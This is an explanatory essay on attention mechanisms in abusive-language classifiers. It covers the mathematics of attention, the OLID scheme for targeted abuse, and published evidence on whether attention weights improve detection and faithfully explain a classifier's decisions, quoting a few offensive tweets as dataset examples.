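# Attention in abusive-language classifiers: whether it helps them find targeted abuse, and whether its weights explain their decisions

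## How attention works in a text classifier, and what targeted abuse is

An abusive-language classifier is a program that estimates the probability that a piece of text, usually a social media post, is abusive. A platform can then delete the post or set it aside for a human moderator. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of posts that people have labelled. Many contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word of the post a weight between 0 and 1 and builds the decision from the weighted words.

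Researchers make two claims for attention. The first is that it helps the classifier focus on the abusive part of a post and so classify better, perhaps even on posts unlike those it was trained on. The second is that the weights show which words the decision rests on. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) made both claims about documents in general in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, writing that attention often improves performance and gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Whether either claim holds for abusive text depends on details of the mechanism and on what one means by abuse and explanation.

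### From words to hidden states

A neural network works on numbers, so the classifier first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. At this stage, "clown" has the same vector in a circus review as in an insult. A recurrent network then processes the vectors in order. At each token, it computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the token's vector and the previous hidden state. Papers in this literature usually use an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with internal gates that help it carry information across long stretches of text.

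Most of these classifiers run two such networks, one from left to right and one from right to left, and join their outputs, so each hidden state carries information about the words on both sides. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, describe each hidden state as containing information about the whole sequence, with a strong focus on the parts around its word. Much of the later argument depends on this. The hidden state at "clown" represents the word together with its context in the sentence, so a weight on that hidden state is not quite a weight on the word.

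A text of twenty tokens now has twenty hidden states, but the final layer of the classifier needs one vector. A designer can take the average of the hidden states, the largest value in each dimension, or a weighted sum in which some tokens count for more than others. Attention pooling is a weighted sum whose weights are computed by the network.

### Additive attention

Bahdanau and colleagues devised the mechanism for translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, which they suspected was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their network computes a fresh weighted sum of the source sentence's hidden states for every word of the translation. It does so in three steps:

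score: eₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

weight: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

text vector: c = Σₜ αₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, and q is the query, the vector that the network compares each token with. In translation, q is the state of the part of the network that generates the output, taken just before each new word, so q and the attention weights change from word to word. The network learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and the dot product with v reduces the result to a single score. This form of attention is called "additive" because of the sum inside the tanh.

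The second step is the softmax function. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by their total, which makes the weights sum to 1. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and v together with the rest of the network, using only the error in the final output and no labels for which words should get weight.

### What changes in classification

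A classifier makes one decision per text and has no partly written translation to supply q. Some other tasks have a natural substitute. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which set off much of the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, uses the hidden representation of the question as the query when the task is to answer a question about a passage. In tasks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence supplies the query. A tweet classified on its own has no accompanying question or second sentence to fill that role.

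Yang and colleagues filled the gap with a vector that the network learns during training and then applies to every text alike. They describe it as a fixed query, "what is the informative word". Their score is

eₜ = u · tanh(Whₜ + b)

where u is the learned vector and b a learned constant. Other designers say that they simply drop the query. The two descriptions come to the same thing, because if q is identical for every text then W₂q is a constant too, and a constant is all that b is. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, put the difference in words: with a query, attention emphasises the elements relevant to that query, and without one it emphasises those "inherently relevant to the task at hand".

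In translation, the attention score measures a match between two things, but in a classifier it depends only on the token's own hidden state. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue on this ground that attention over a single text is a learned gate controlling how much of each hidden state passes through, and that its weights should not count as attention in the original sense. One can accept the algebra and still doubt the conclusion, since a gate that opened for insults and closed for everything else would be informative enough. Still, because the scores are computed differently, good results for attention in translation are weak evidence about how it works on tweets.

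A final layer takes the dot product of the text vector c and a learned vector θ, then turns the result, x, into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

### A worked example

For example, a network might compute scores of 0, 2 and 1 for the three words of the insult "you stupid clown". The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.389 and 2.718, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights.

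| Token | Score | Exponential | Attention weight | Uniform weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| stupid | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.333 |
| clown | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.333 |

A word that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 10, 12 and 11 give the same weights as 0, 2 and 1. Because the weights must sum to 1, some word gets the highest weight in every text, even a polite one. A high weight therefore doesn't show by itself that the network has found anything abusive.

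The last column shows uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight, so the text vector is a plain average. It is the natural control for learned attention. Yang and colleagues note that their network reduces to uniform attention if the learned vector u is all zeros.

Suppose also that the dot products of θ with the three hidden states are 0.5, 2 and 3, where a higher number means stronger evidence of abuse. The weighted sum is 0.090 × 0.5 + 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 3, or about 2.11, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.89. Under uniform attention, the sum is 1.83 and the probability is 0.86. In general, a token's contribution is its weight times the evidence in its hidden state, so the weight alone does not determine the contribution. In this invented example, "clown" carries the strongest evidence but has a much lower weight than "stupid". Very different weights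 can also produce nearly the same decision, particularly when each hidden state already contains information from the other tokens.

### Self-attention in transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no recurrent network at all. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) replaced the additive score with a dot product, which is much faster to compute:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

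In self-attention, every token supplies its own query, a key to compare with other tokens' queries, and a value to include in the weighted sum. The matrices Q, K and V stack these vectors for the whole text, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. Without the division by √d, the dot product does worse than the additive score when the vectors have many dimensions. The result is a new vector for each token, built from all the tokens. A transformer runs several copies of self-attention, called heads, in parallel in each of its stacked layers.

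BERT is a transformer that researchers often train further as a classifier. *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) reports that the base version, which it used on offensive tweets, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head has its own set of attention weights, so there are 144 sets. For a text of 20 tokens, each set has 20 × 20 = 400 weights, so the network computes 57,600 in total, while a recurrent classifier with attention pooling computes 20. The decision comes from the final vector of CLS (for "classification"), a special token that the system adds to the text and that corresponds to no word in it. To find which words got the most weight in a transformer, a researcher must first choose a layer and a head, or a way of combining them, whereas a recurrent classifier has only one set of weights. Most of the evidence on abusive language concerns recurrent classifiers and does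 not necessarily apply to transformers.

### Targeted abuse

Swearing at a broken printer and swearing at a person may use the same words, but a moderator will usually care much more about the second. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, built this distinction into the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which contains 14,100 English tweets labelled at three levels. Level A labels a tweet as offensive if it contains any profanity or any veiled or direct insult or threat. Level B applies only to offensive tweets and records whether the offence has a target. Level C applies only to targeted ones and records whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation, an event or an issue. The examples below are OLID tweets that Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, without the placeholders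 for user names, and the counts come from Zampieri and colleagues.

| Level A | Level B | Level C | Example | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | – | – | "you are also the king of taste" | 9,460 |
| Offensive | Untargeted | – | "What insanely ridiculous bullshit." | 551 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Individual | "Anyone care what that dirtbag says?" | 2,507 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Group | "Poor sad liberals. No hope for them." | 1,152 |
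| Offensive | Targeted | Other | "LMAOYOU SUCK NFL" | 430 |

Targeted abuse is whatever falls in the last three rows. Zampieri and colleagues note that people often call insults against individuals cyberbullying, and that many insults against groups are what people commonly understand as hate speech. But OLID's groups include political ones, and many definitions of hate speech would not cover an insult to liberals. The scheme remains in use. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026), for example, trains and tests its classifiers on OLID.

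The examples also show why targeted abuse is a harder test for attention than swearing is. The untargeted tweet has a swear word and the tweet about liberals has none, so a list of bad words would get both wrong if the task were to find attacks on somebody. Targeted abuse combines a hostile expression with a reference to someone, and sometimes that reference is only implied. OLID labels whole tweets, so a classifier trained on it has to learn which tokens matter without labels for individual words.

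People find the finer distinctions difficult as well. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, applied the same scheme to new English tweets and measured annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.988 on whether a tweet was offensive, 0.818 on whether it had a target and 0.630 on what kind of target. The sample was small and contained only tweets that a classifier had already flagged, so the first figure is probably too high, but the decline across the three levels is still informative. Annotators disagreed about the kind of target partly because they had to choose one label even when a tweet attacked several targets of different kinds.

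OLID was built by searching Twitter for phrases such as "you are" and political keywords such as "liberals", with the aim that about 30% of the tweets would be offensive. Rosenthal and colleagues put the share in a random sample below 3%. A network trained on OLID may well learn to associate the word "liberals" with abuse simply because of how the tweets were collected.

The uneven classes can also make accuracy misleading. In OLID's test set, 620 of the 860 tweets are not offensive, so a program that gives every tweet that label is right 72% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts assigned to the class that belong in it) and recall (the share of posts belonging in the class that are assigned to it). The program that labels every tweet not offensive has a macro F1 of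 only 0.42. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, made macro F1 the official measure of OffensEval, a public contest on OLID. Some studies instead report AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen abusive post above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Better classification and explanation

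With these measures, the first claim is fairly easy to test. A researcher trains the same classifier twice, once with learned attention weights and once with uniform attention, and compares the two on posts that neither version was trained on. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, use this control on several kinds of text and argue that it also bears on the second claim. If uniform attention does just as well, there is little point in treating the learned weights as an explanation. But a gain in F1 from learned weights would show only that they are useful overall, not whether the top-weighted word in a given tweet determined the classifier's decision.

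Judging the second claim requires a standard for good explanations, and people often confuse two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation as plausible if it convinces people, and as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. If a classifier has learned the shortcut mentioned above, it might flag a tweet because it contains "liberals" while its weights highlight a swear word elsewhere in the tweet. A moderator would accept this explanation because it is plausible, even though it is unfaithful. If the weights had highlighted "liberals", the explanation would have been faithful but seemed wrong to the moderator, and someone might have fixed the classifier.

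Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, because it leads people to trust a system that does not deserve it. Their example is a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending. They also conclude from the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an improvement in users' performance show that explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not explain how the system reached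 its answers.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, called a rationale, and researchers measure how much the highest attention weights overlap with those words. But annotators may stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so a high weight on an unmarked word is not always a mistake.

### Deletion tests

For faithfulness the usual method is to delete words and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use two measures. In both, "label" means the label that the model itself predicted, right or wrong, and p is the probability the model gives it:

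comprehensiveness = p(label | text) − p(label | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(label | text) − p(label | highlighted words only)

If the model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should lower the predicted probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should lower it very little, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. Suppose a classifier gives "you stupid clown" a 0.89 probability of being offensive, "you clown" 0.55 and "stupid" alone 0.84. If "stupid" is the highlighted word, comprehensiveness is 0.34 (0.89 − 0.55) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.89 − 0.84), both good results. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the highlighted words raised the predicted probability.

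Attention weights are continuous, but the formulas require a definite set of words. DeYoung and colleagues take the k words with the highest weights, where k is the average length of a human rationale in that dataset. Alternatively, they delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also run the test with random scores in place of weights. This baseline is essential because deleting almost any words can change a classifier's output. On movie reviews, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058.

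A related measure, gradient importance, leaves every word in place and uses calculus to find how strongly the output responds to a very small change in each word's input. Researchers then check whether the words with high attention weights also have high gradients.

Deletion tests also have weaknesses. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume each part of the text contributes independently of the others, which is often untrue of language. If a tweet contains two insults and either would be enough for the classifier to label it abusive, deleting one barely changes the output, so the deleted word appears unimportant. Deletion also often leaves a string of words unlike anything in the network's training data, so some of the change in output may be due to the unusual input.

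Deletion scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 on a dataset of medical trial reports, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2 (out of 100). The same procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65. Few people who study abusive language have any reason to cheat in this way, so the result doesn't justify discarding their deletion scores. It does make comparisons between differently built classifiers risky. Comparing several explanations of the same classifier is safer.

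## The view that attention helps a classifier concentrate on abuse

Supporters of attention in abusive-language classifiers start from machine translation, where it brought a large gain that several groups reproduced. They argue that abuse detection is a similar problem because a few words decide whether a post is abusive, so a network that can give those words more weight should do better. They also point to classifiers with attention that score well on abusive text and give high weights to insults. The translation results are the strongest part of this case, but the inference from translation to classification is much weaker.

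### The gain in translation

Early neural translation systems used two recurrent networks, an encoder that turned the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and a decoder that generated the translation from it. Experiments had shown that translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the fixed-length vector was the cause and added attention to replace it.

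To test the idea, Bahdanau and colleagues trained systems with and without attention on the same 348 million words of English–French text, for about five days each. They trained each kind twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The systems then translated 3,003 new sentences from the news. They scored the translations with BLEU, the usual measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The networks' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words of each language, so they also give scores for the sentences that contain no unknown words. For comparison, they include Moses, a conventional system that assembles translations from a statistical table of phrases.

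| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, longer training | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added 7.6 points in one pair and 8.9 in the other. The system with attention that was trained only on the shorter sentences even beat the system without attention that was trained on the longer ones.

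The results by sentence length fit the explanation. BLEU dropped steeply on longer sentences without attention, but with attention and the longer training sentences, it did not drop even at 50 words or more. In one example, about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker", the system without attention translated the beginning correctly but ended with the French for "based on his state of health". The system with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

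This comparison is flawed because the system with attention also had an encoder that read the sentence in both directions, while the other read it only from left to right. Some of the gain could have come from the encoder. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) varied one component at a time on English–German translation, with four training runs for each setting. A two-layer encoder scored 21.78 BLEU when it read in both directions and 20.98 when it read in one. Additive attention scored between 22.10 and 22.47 depending on its size, and the two versions without attention scored 9.98 and 11.57. Attention therefore raised the score by much more than reading in both directions did. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) had earlier reported a gain of 5.0 points from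 a form of attention restricted to part of the source sentence.

Britz and colleagues are less sure why attention helps. One of their systems without attention gave the decoder the encoder's summary of the sentence at every step, and they were surprised by how badly it did. They also found that attention made the training updates to the decoder's states much larger. They suggest that attention may work mainly as a shortcut for the error signal during training, and less as a memory that the decoder consults. If they are right, a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the weights pick out the relevant words.

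### Whether translation weights match the words

Bahdanau and colleagues published four pictures of the weights, each a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, in which brighter squares stand for higher weights. They chose three of the four sentences at random from the test sentences of 10 to 20 words without unknown words, which is better practice than picking the best-looking examples. The bright squares lie mostly along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, and leave it where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", which French reverses into "zone économique européenne", the weight goes first to "Area" and then moves back one word at a time.

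Another picture shows why a strict one-to-one match would be undesirable. To translate "the" in "the man", the system has to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", depending on the noun. The weights for "l'" fall on both "the" and "man". So even in translation, a high weight on a word can mean that it helps determine how a neighbouring word is translated.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, checked the match on a larger scale. They ran fast-align, a standard statistical program for pairing words across two languages, on the source sentences and the neural system's output. Then they counted how often the source word with the highest attention weight was the one fast-align chose. For English–German, and for Czech and Russian in both directions, the two agreed on 72.5% to 78.0% of words. The aligned words received about 60% to 65% of the total weight.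 Fast-align also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement between two methods, not correctness.

For German–English the agreement was 14.9%. In the example that Koehn and Knowles show, nearly all of the attention falls one position away from the right word, yet the system translated well. They call this language pair an outlier but add that they had seen equally large divergences with other training data, and they know of no intuitive explanation. The hidden state beside a word may contain enough information about that word for the decoder to use it instead. Anyone who read these weights as pointing to the source word would be misled, and an abuse classifier with the same offset would highlight the word next to the insult.

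Koehn and Knowles also argue that attention does more than align words, since the right translation of a verb may depend on its subject and object. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) supports this with an analysis by part of speech. When the system writes a noun, attention is concentrated and agrees fairly well with alignment. When it writes a verb, much of the weight goes to other words, which the paper describes as useful information rather than an error. The pictures of attention are generally reliable as a rough guide, with one major exception.

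Attention did not fully solve the problem of translating long sentences. In English–Spanish tests by Koehn and Knowles, a neural system with attention beat a phrase-based one on sentences of up to about 60 tokens but did worse on longer ones. Beyond 80 tokens, its translations were too short.

### Why abuse looks like a suitable case

Abusive posts often contain a lot of harmless text. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and asked annotators to mark the words that justified labelling a post hateful or offensive. The annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per post on average, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the marked words would typically get less than a quarter of the weight.

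Longer comments may mix abusive and harmless sentences. In *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts*, Gong, Valido and colleagues (2021) had 17 psychology students label 11,540 YouTube comments, first as a whole and then sentence by sentence. Of the abusive comments, 43.4% contained both kinds of sentence. Some used abuse to defend the victim of someone else's abuse.

Learned attention weights can keep a short insult's contribution large even when the harmless text around it is long. Suppose that the hidden state of an insult carries evidence of 3, on the scale of the earlier worked example, and that every other word carries 0. Under uniform attention, the insult contributes 0.60 to the total in a post of five words but only 0.09 in a comment of 32 words, the average length in the YouTube data. If the insult's attention score is five points higher than the other words' scores,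 it contributes 2.92 in the short post and 2.48 in the long comment.

The other half of the argument concerns words whose meaning depends on how they are used. Mathew and colleagues point out that "bitch" is common in rap lyrics. In their dataset, "white" is one of the three content words annotators most often marked in offensive posts, although most uses of the word have nothing to do with abuse. A fixed list of bad words can't handle such cases. Yang and colleagues argued more generally that a network without attention might do well enough on documents if words were important or unimportant in themselves, but that their importance depends heavily on context.

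Yang and colleagues supported this with restaurant and business reviews. They plotted the attention weights of "good" separately for reviews with one to five stars. The weights cluster near the bottom of the range in one-star reviews and rise with the rating. "Bad" shows the opposite trend. A word's weight therefore depends on its context and, as one would expect, is higher when the word matches the rating. Since the plots cover a whole test set, they are better evidence than a few chosen examples.

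### Where the analogy weakens

Attention means a translation model doesn't have to compress a sentence into one vector, but a classifier with attention still does. Its final layer receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states, which is a single vector of fixed length. A translation decoder must use "Area" for one output word and "European" for another, so its weights have to change between words. A classifier produces one label and computes only one set of weights per post.

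A classifier also has much less information to preserve. A good translation of a 50-word sentence must keep nearly everything in it, whereas a classifier needs only enough information to decide whether a post is abusive. There is no obvious reason why a vector of several hundred numbers should be too small for that. Tweets are also short. Bahdanau and colleagues found some improvement from attention at every length, but the problem they set out to solve was worst in sentences about twice as long as the average post in the HateXplain data.

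Only the analogy's argument about dilution holds up, and it has limits too. A recurrent network can carry information about an insult into the hidden states of the surrounding words, so that a plain average counts the insult many times. Taking the largest value in each dimension also keeps a long harmless passage from diluting a single strong signal, without any attention weights.

The argument from context has a similar gap, because hidden states reflect context even without attention. The hidden state for "white" can carry strong evidence of abuse in a racist tweet and none in a paint advertisement, even if both get the same weight. Attention gives the network another way to use context. The plots for "good" and "bad" show that the weights change with context, but not that the classifier needs those weights to take context into account.

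Vashishth and colleagues tested the analogy by replacing learned attention weights with uniform ones, during both training and testing, in translation systems and text classifiers. In translation systems with additive attention, BLEU fell from 31.3 to 20.9 on one English–German dataset and from 12.6 to 3.9 on another. In two classifiers, tested on three datasets of reviews and one of news articles, accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.2 percentage points.

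This seriously weakens the argument from translation, but it doesn't quite settle the matter for abuse, because none of the four datasets contains abuse labels. A reviewer often repeats an opinion in several places, so averaging may lose little, while an abusive comment may contain just one insult. That reply is reasonable, but it means the evidence has to come from abusive text.

The need for focus also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a comment tells another user not to fret and then calls that user an obscene name. A recurrent classifier with attention, trained only on labels for whole comments, correctly flagged the comment as abusive but gave the high weight to "fret". Attention should help most with mixed comments like this one, but they report that such classifiers do poorly on them because they struggle to identify which part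 is abusive.

### Four datasets of abusive text

*Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) reported that attention improved a recurrent classifier of user comments and highlighted suspicious words "for free". *Pay "Attention" to Your Context when Classifying Abusive Language* (Chakrabarty, Gupta and Muresan, 2019) gave the fullest statement of the view. In 2021, Gong and colleagues still called its classifier the state of the art.

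Chakrabarty and colleagues used four existing datasets. Waseem and Hovy's has 15,844 tweets labeled as racism, sexism or none. Davidson and colleagues' has about 25,000 tweets, which annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Golbeck and colleagues' has 20,362 tweets labeled as harassment or not. Wulczyn and colleagues' has about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labeled as personal attacks or not.

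The classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, either single or stacked so that one reads the output of another. Each came with two kinds of attention. One was the mechanism of Yang and colleagues, who call its learned vector u the context vector. The other leaves out u and uses tanh(Whₜ + b) directly as the score.

The measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each by the size of its class. A classifier that always chose the most common label would score between 56 and 66 on the three Twitter datasets.

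| Dataset | Single, no context vector | Single, context vector | Stacked, no context vector | Stacked, context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism | 83.34 | 83.24 | 83.69 | 84.25 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 89.27 | 89.83 | 89.95 | 91.10 |
| Harassment | 69.18 | 70.01 | 70.57 | 72.75 |
| Wikipedia attacks | 94.22 | 94.87 | 95.11 | 95.48 |

The context vector helped in seven of the eight comparisons. In the stacked classifier it added between 0.37 and 2.18 points, with the largest gain on harassment. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant.

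Other choices mattered more than the context vector. Stacking raised the scores of classifiers that already had the context vector by 0.61 to 2.74 points. On every dataset, this was more than the context vector added to the stacked classifier. The initial word vectors made an even larger difference on the Twitter data. Replacing vectors trained on tweets with ELMo, a set of context-sensitive vectors trained on news and Wikipedia, lowered scores by 1.15 to 3.97 points.

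Weighted F1 can hide changes in small classes, so the results per class are more informative. In the stacked classifier, the context vector raised F1 from 74 to 79 on racism, from 73 to 75 on sexism and from 35 to 40 on hate speech. Offensive language, by far the largest class in its dataset, stayed at 95. The gains came where the classifier was weakest, as one would expect if the context vector helped with difficult cases. But F1 on hate speech was still poor, and these figures come from one test split per dataset. Each split of the first dataset is a tenth of the data and would contain fewer than 200 racist tweets, so a few decisions could move the racism score by a point or two.

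Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the advantage to the context vector, which they call a global measure of importance, learned from how words are used across the training data. Without it, they say, attention is based only on the words of the tweet being classified. Their example is a tweet that contains no slur but doubts that women can make tough military decisions. Only the version with the context vector classified it as sexist, and they pair it with similar training tweets, such as one objecting to women announcing football games.

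The explanation is not convincing as it stands. Both versions learned the matrix W and the constant b from the same training data, including those similar tweets. After training, both compute a token's score from its hidden state and from numbers that are the same for every tweet.

The formulas suggest another explanation. Without the context vector, the tanh must produce a single number between −1 and 1 for each token, so no token can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a tweet of 20 tokens, no token can get more than 28% of the total. The context vector removes this limit because its entries can grow during training. On this reading, the experiment compared attention that can concentrate sharply on one or two words with attention that can't, and the first kind did slightly better, which would be modest support for the view that concentration helps. But the extra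 parameters may have helped for some unrelated reason, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of attention itself, because all four classifiers had it. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train the same LSTM with an average or a maximum in place of the weighted sum. They compared their best classifier with earlier systems, some without attention, and it scored higher on two of the Twitter datasets. On harassment, it scored 72.7 against 68.6 for a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of characters and words. But those systems differ from theirs in much more than attention. The scores also come from training and testing within one dataset, and the classifier did worse on harassment when they trained it on the other Twitter data.

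### The heat maps

Chakrabarty and colleagues also offer visual evidence. They printed four tweets of different kinds, two Wikipedia comments and a pair of tweets about Islam, with each word shaded according to its attention weight. In the first six texts, the darkest shading falls on words that signal abuse. They conclude that the classifier learned to focus on the keywords that make a text abusive.

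Chakrabarty and colleagues take the pair of tweets about Islam as evidence that the classifier distinguishes two uses of the same word. In the first tweet, which annotators labelled as not racist, the writer predicts that Obama will prove "kinder to islam" than future Western leaders. In the second, labelled racist, the writer wonders how anyone could "take such a vile religion as islam". The word "islam" gets a much higher weight in the second tweet than in the first. A keyword list could not make this distinction, and moderators would welcome it because flagging every mention of a religion would catch many harmless posts.

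The high weight on "Islam" in the second tweet might reflect the word's position as much as its hostile use. "Islam" is the fifth word of the first tweet but the last word of the second. By the last word, the left-to-right LSTM has read the whole tweet, including "vile", so its hidden state there summarizes everything before it. Softmax weights also depend on the other words in the text, which makes a comparison between two different tweets hard to interpret. A better test would take many tweets containing the word, vary its position and compare the weights in abusive and harmless uses, much as Yang and colleagues did for "good" and "bad".

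Chakrabarty and colleagues also selected all eight posts, and they don't say how they chose them or how often the highest weight fell on a harmless word. They mention the classifier's decision for four of the posts, and it was correct each time. The "fret" comment shows that a classifier of this type can decide correctly with the weight in the wrong place, and eight selected examples of well-placed weight can't show how common that is.

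Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They describe the weights as "indicative of the classifier decision" in multiple examples, but also cite Jain and Wallace's claim that attention is not explanation. As a next step, they propose measuring how well the highest weights correlate with the words that people choose. This would replace the selected pictures with a number, but it would test whether the weights are plausible, whereas Jain and Wallace object that they may not be faithful.

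## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions

Jain and Wallace argue that attention weights often do not explain the predictions of recurrent classifiers. The darkest words in a heat map of an abusive tweet may therefore not be why the classifier flagged it, although people who see the map will usually assume they are. Jain and Wallace's opening example is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". A bidirectional LSTM with attention gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and "waste" had a high weight. They then replaced the weights with a very different set that favoured the word "was", without changing the rest of the network. The probability was still 0.01. Because both sets of weights fit the output equally well, Jain and Wallace see no reason to believe that the first set shows why the network classified the review as negative.

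### Two requirements

Jain and Wallace expect attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of how important each word is. They also expect different weights to lead to different predictions, because otherwise both sets of weights would explain the same prediction equally well.

Both requirements are disputable. Agreement with another measure is informative only if that measure is sound, and Jain and Wallace say they don't regard any of theirs as ground truth. The requirement about different weights is hard to meet when a text contains two sufficient reasons for a decision, such as a post with two insults. A heat map that highlighted only one insult would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace accept this complication, but maintain that a model should highlight all the plausible reasons.

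They ran their tests on question answering, inference between sentences and seven binary classification datasets. These contain film reviews (two datasets), news articles, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, tweets that may mention a drug side effect, and hospital discharge summaries (two datasets). The main network was a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention. Dot-product attention gave broadly similar results.

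For contrast, they also trained networks with a much simpler encoder, which passes each word's vector through one small layer without using the neighbouring words. They call it the "average" encoder, although these networks still combine the words with learned attention weights.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. One was gradient importance, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was a leave-one-out score, the change in the output after deleting that word alone.

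They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means they agree on 55%. The table shows the mean τ, with a range where the two classes differ.

| Dataset | Average tokens | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Average encoder, gradient |
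|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

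With the LSTM, the correlations are positive but modest, and on the newsgroup posts they are close to zero. With the average encoder, they are much higher on every dataset. So the low correlations arise when attention is used on top of a recurrent network, and do not reflect a general fault of attention.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, which is a weakness here because most words in a 179-word review have attention weights close to zero, and their order is more or less arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, those two agree considerably better than either agrees with the LSTM's attention weights. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention and the other scores agree on the few most important words.

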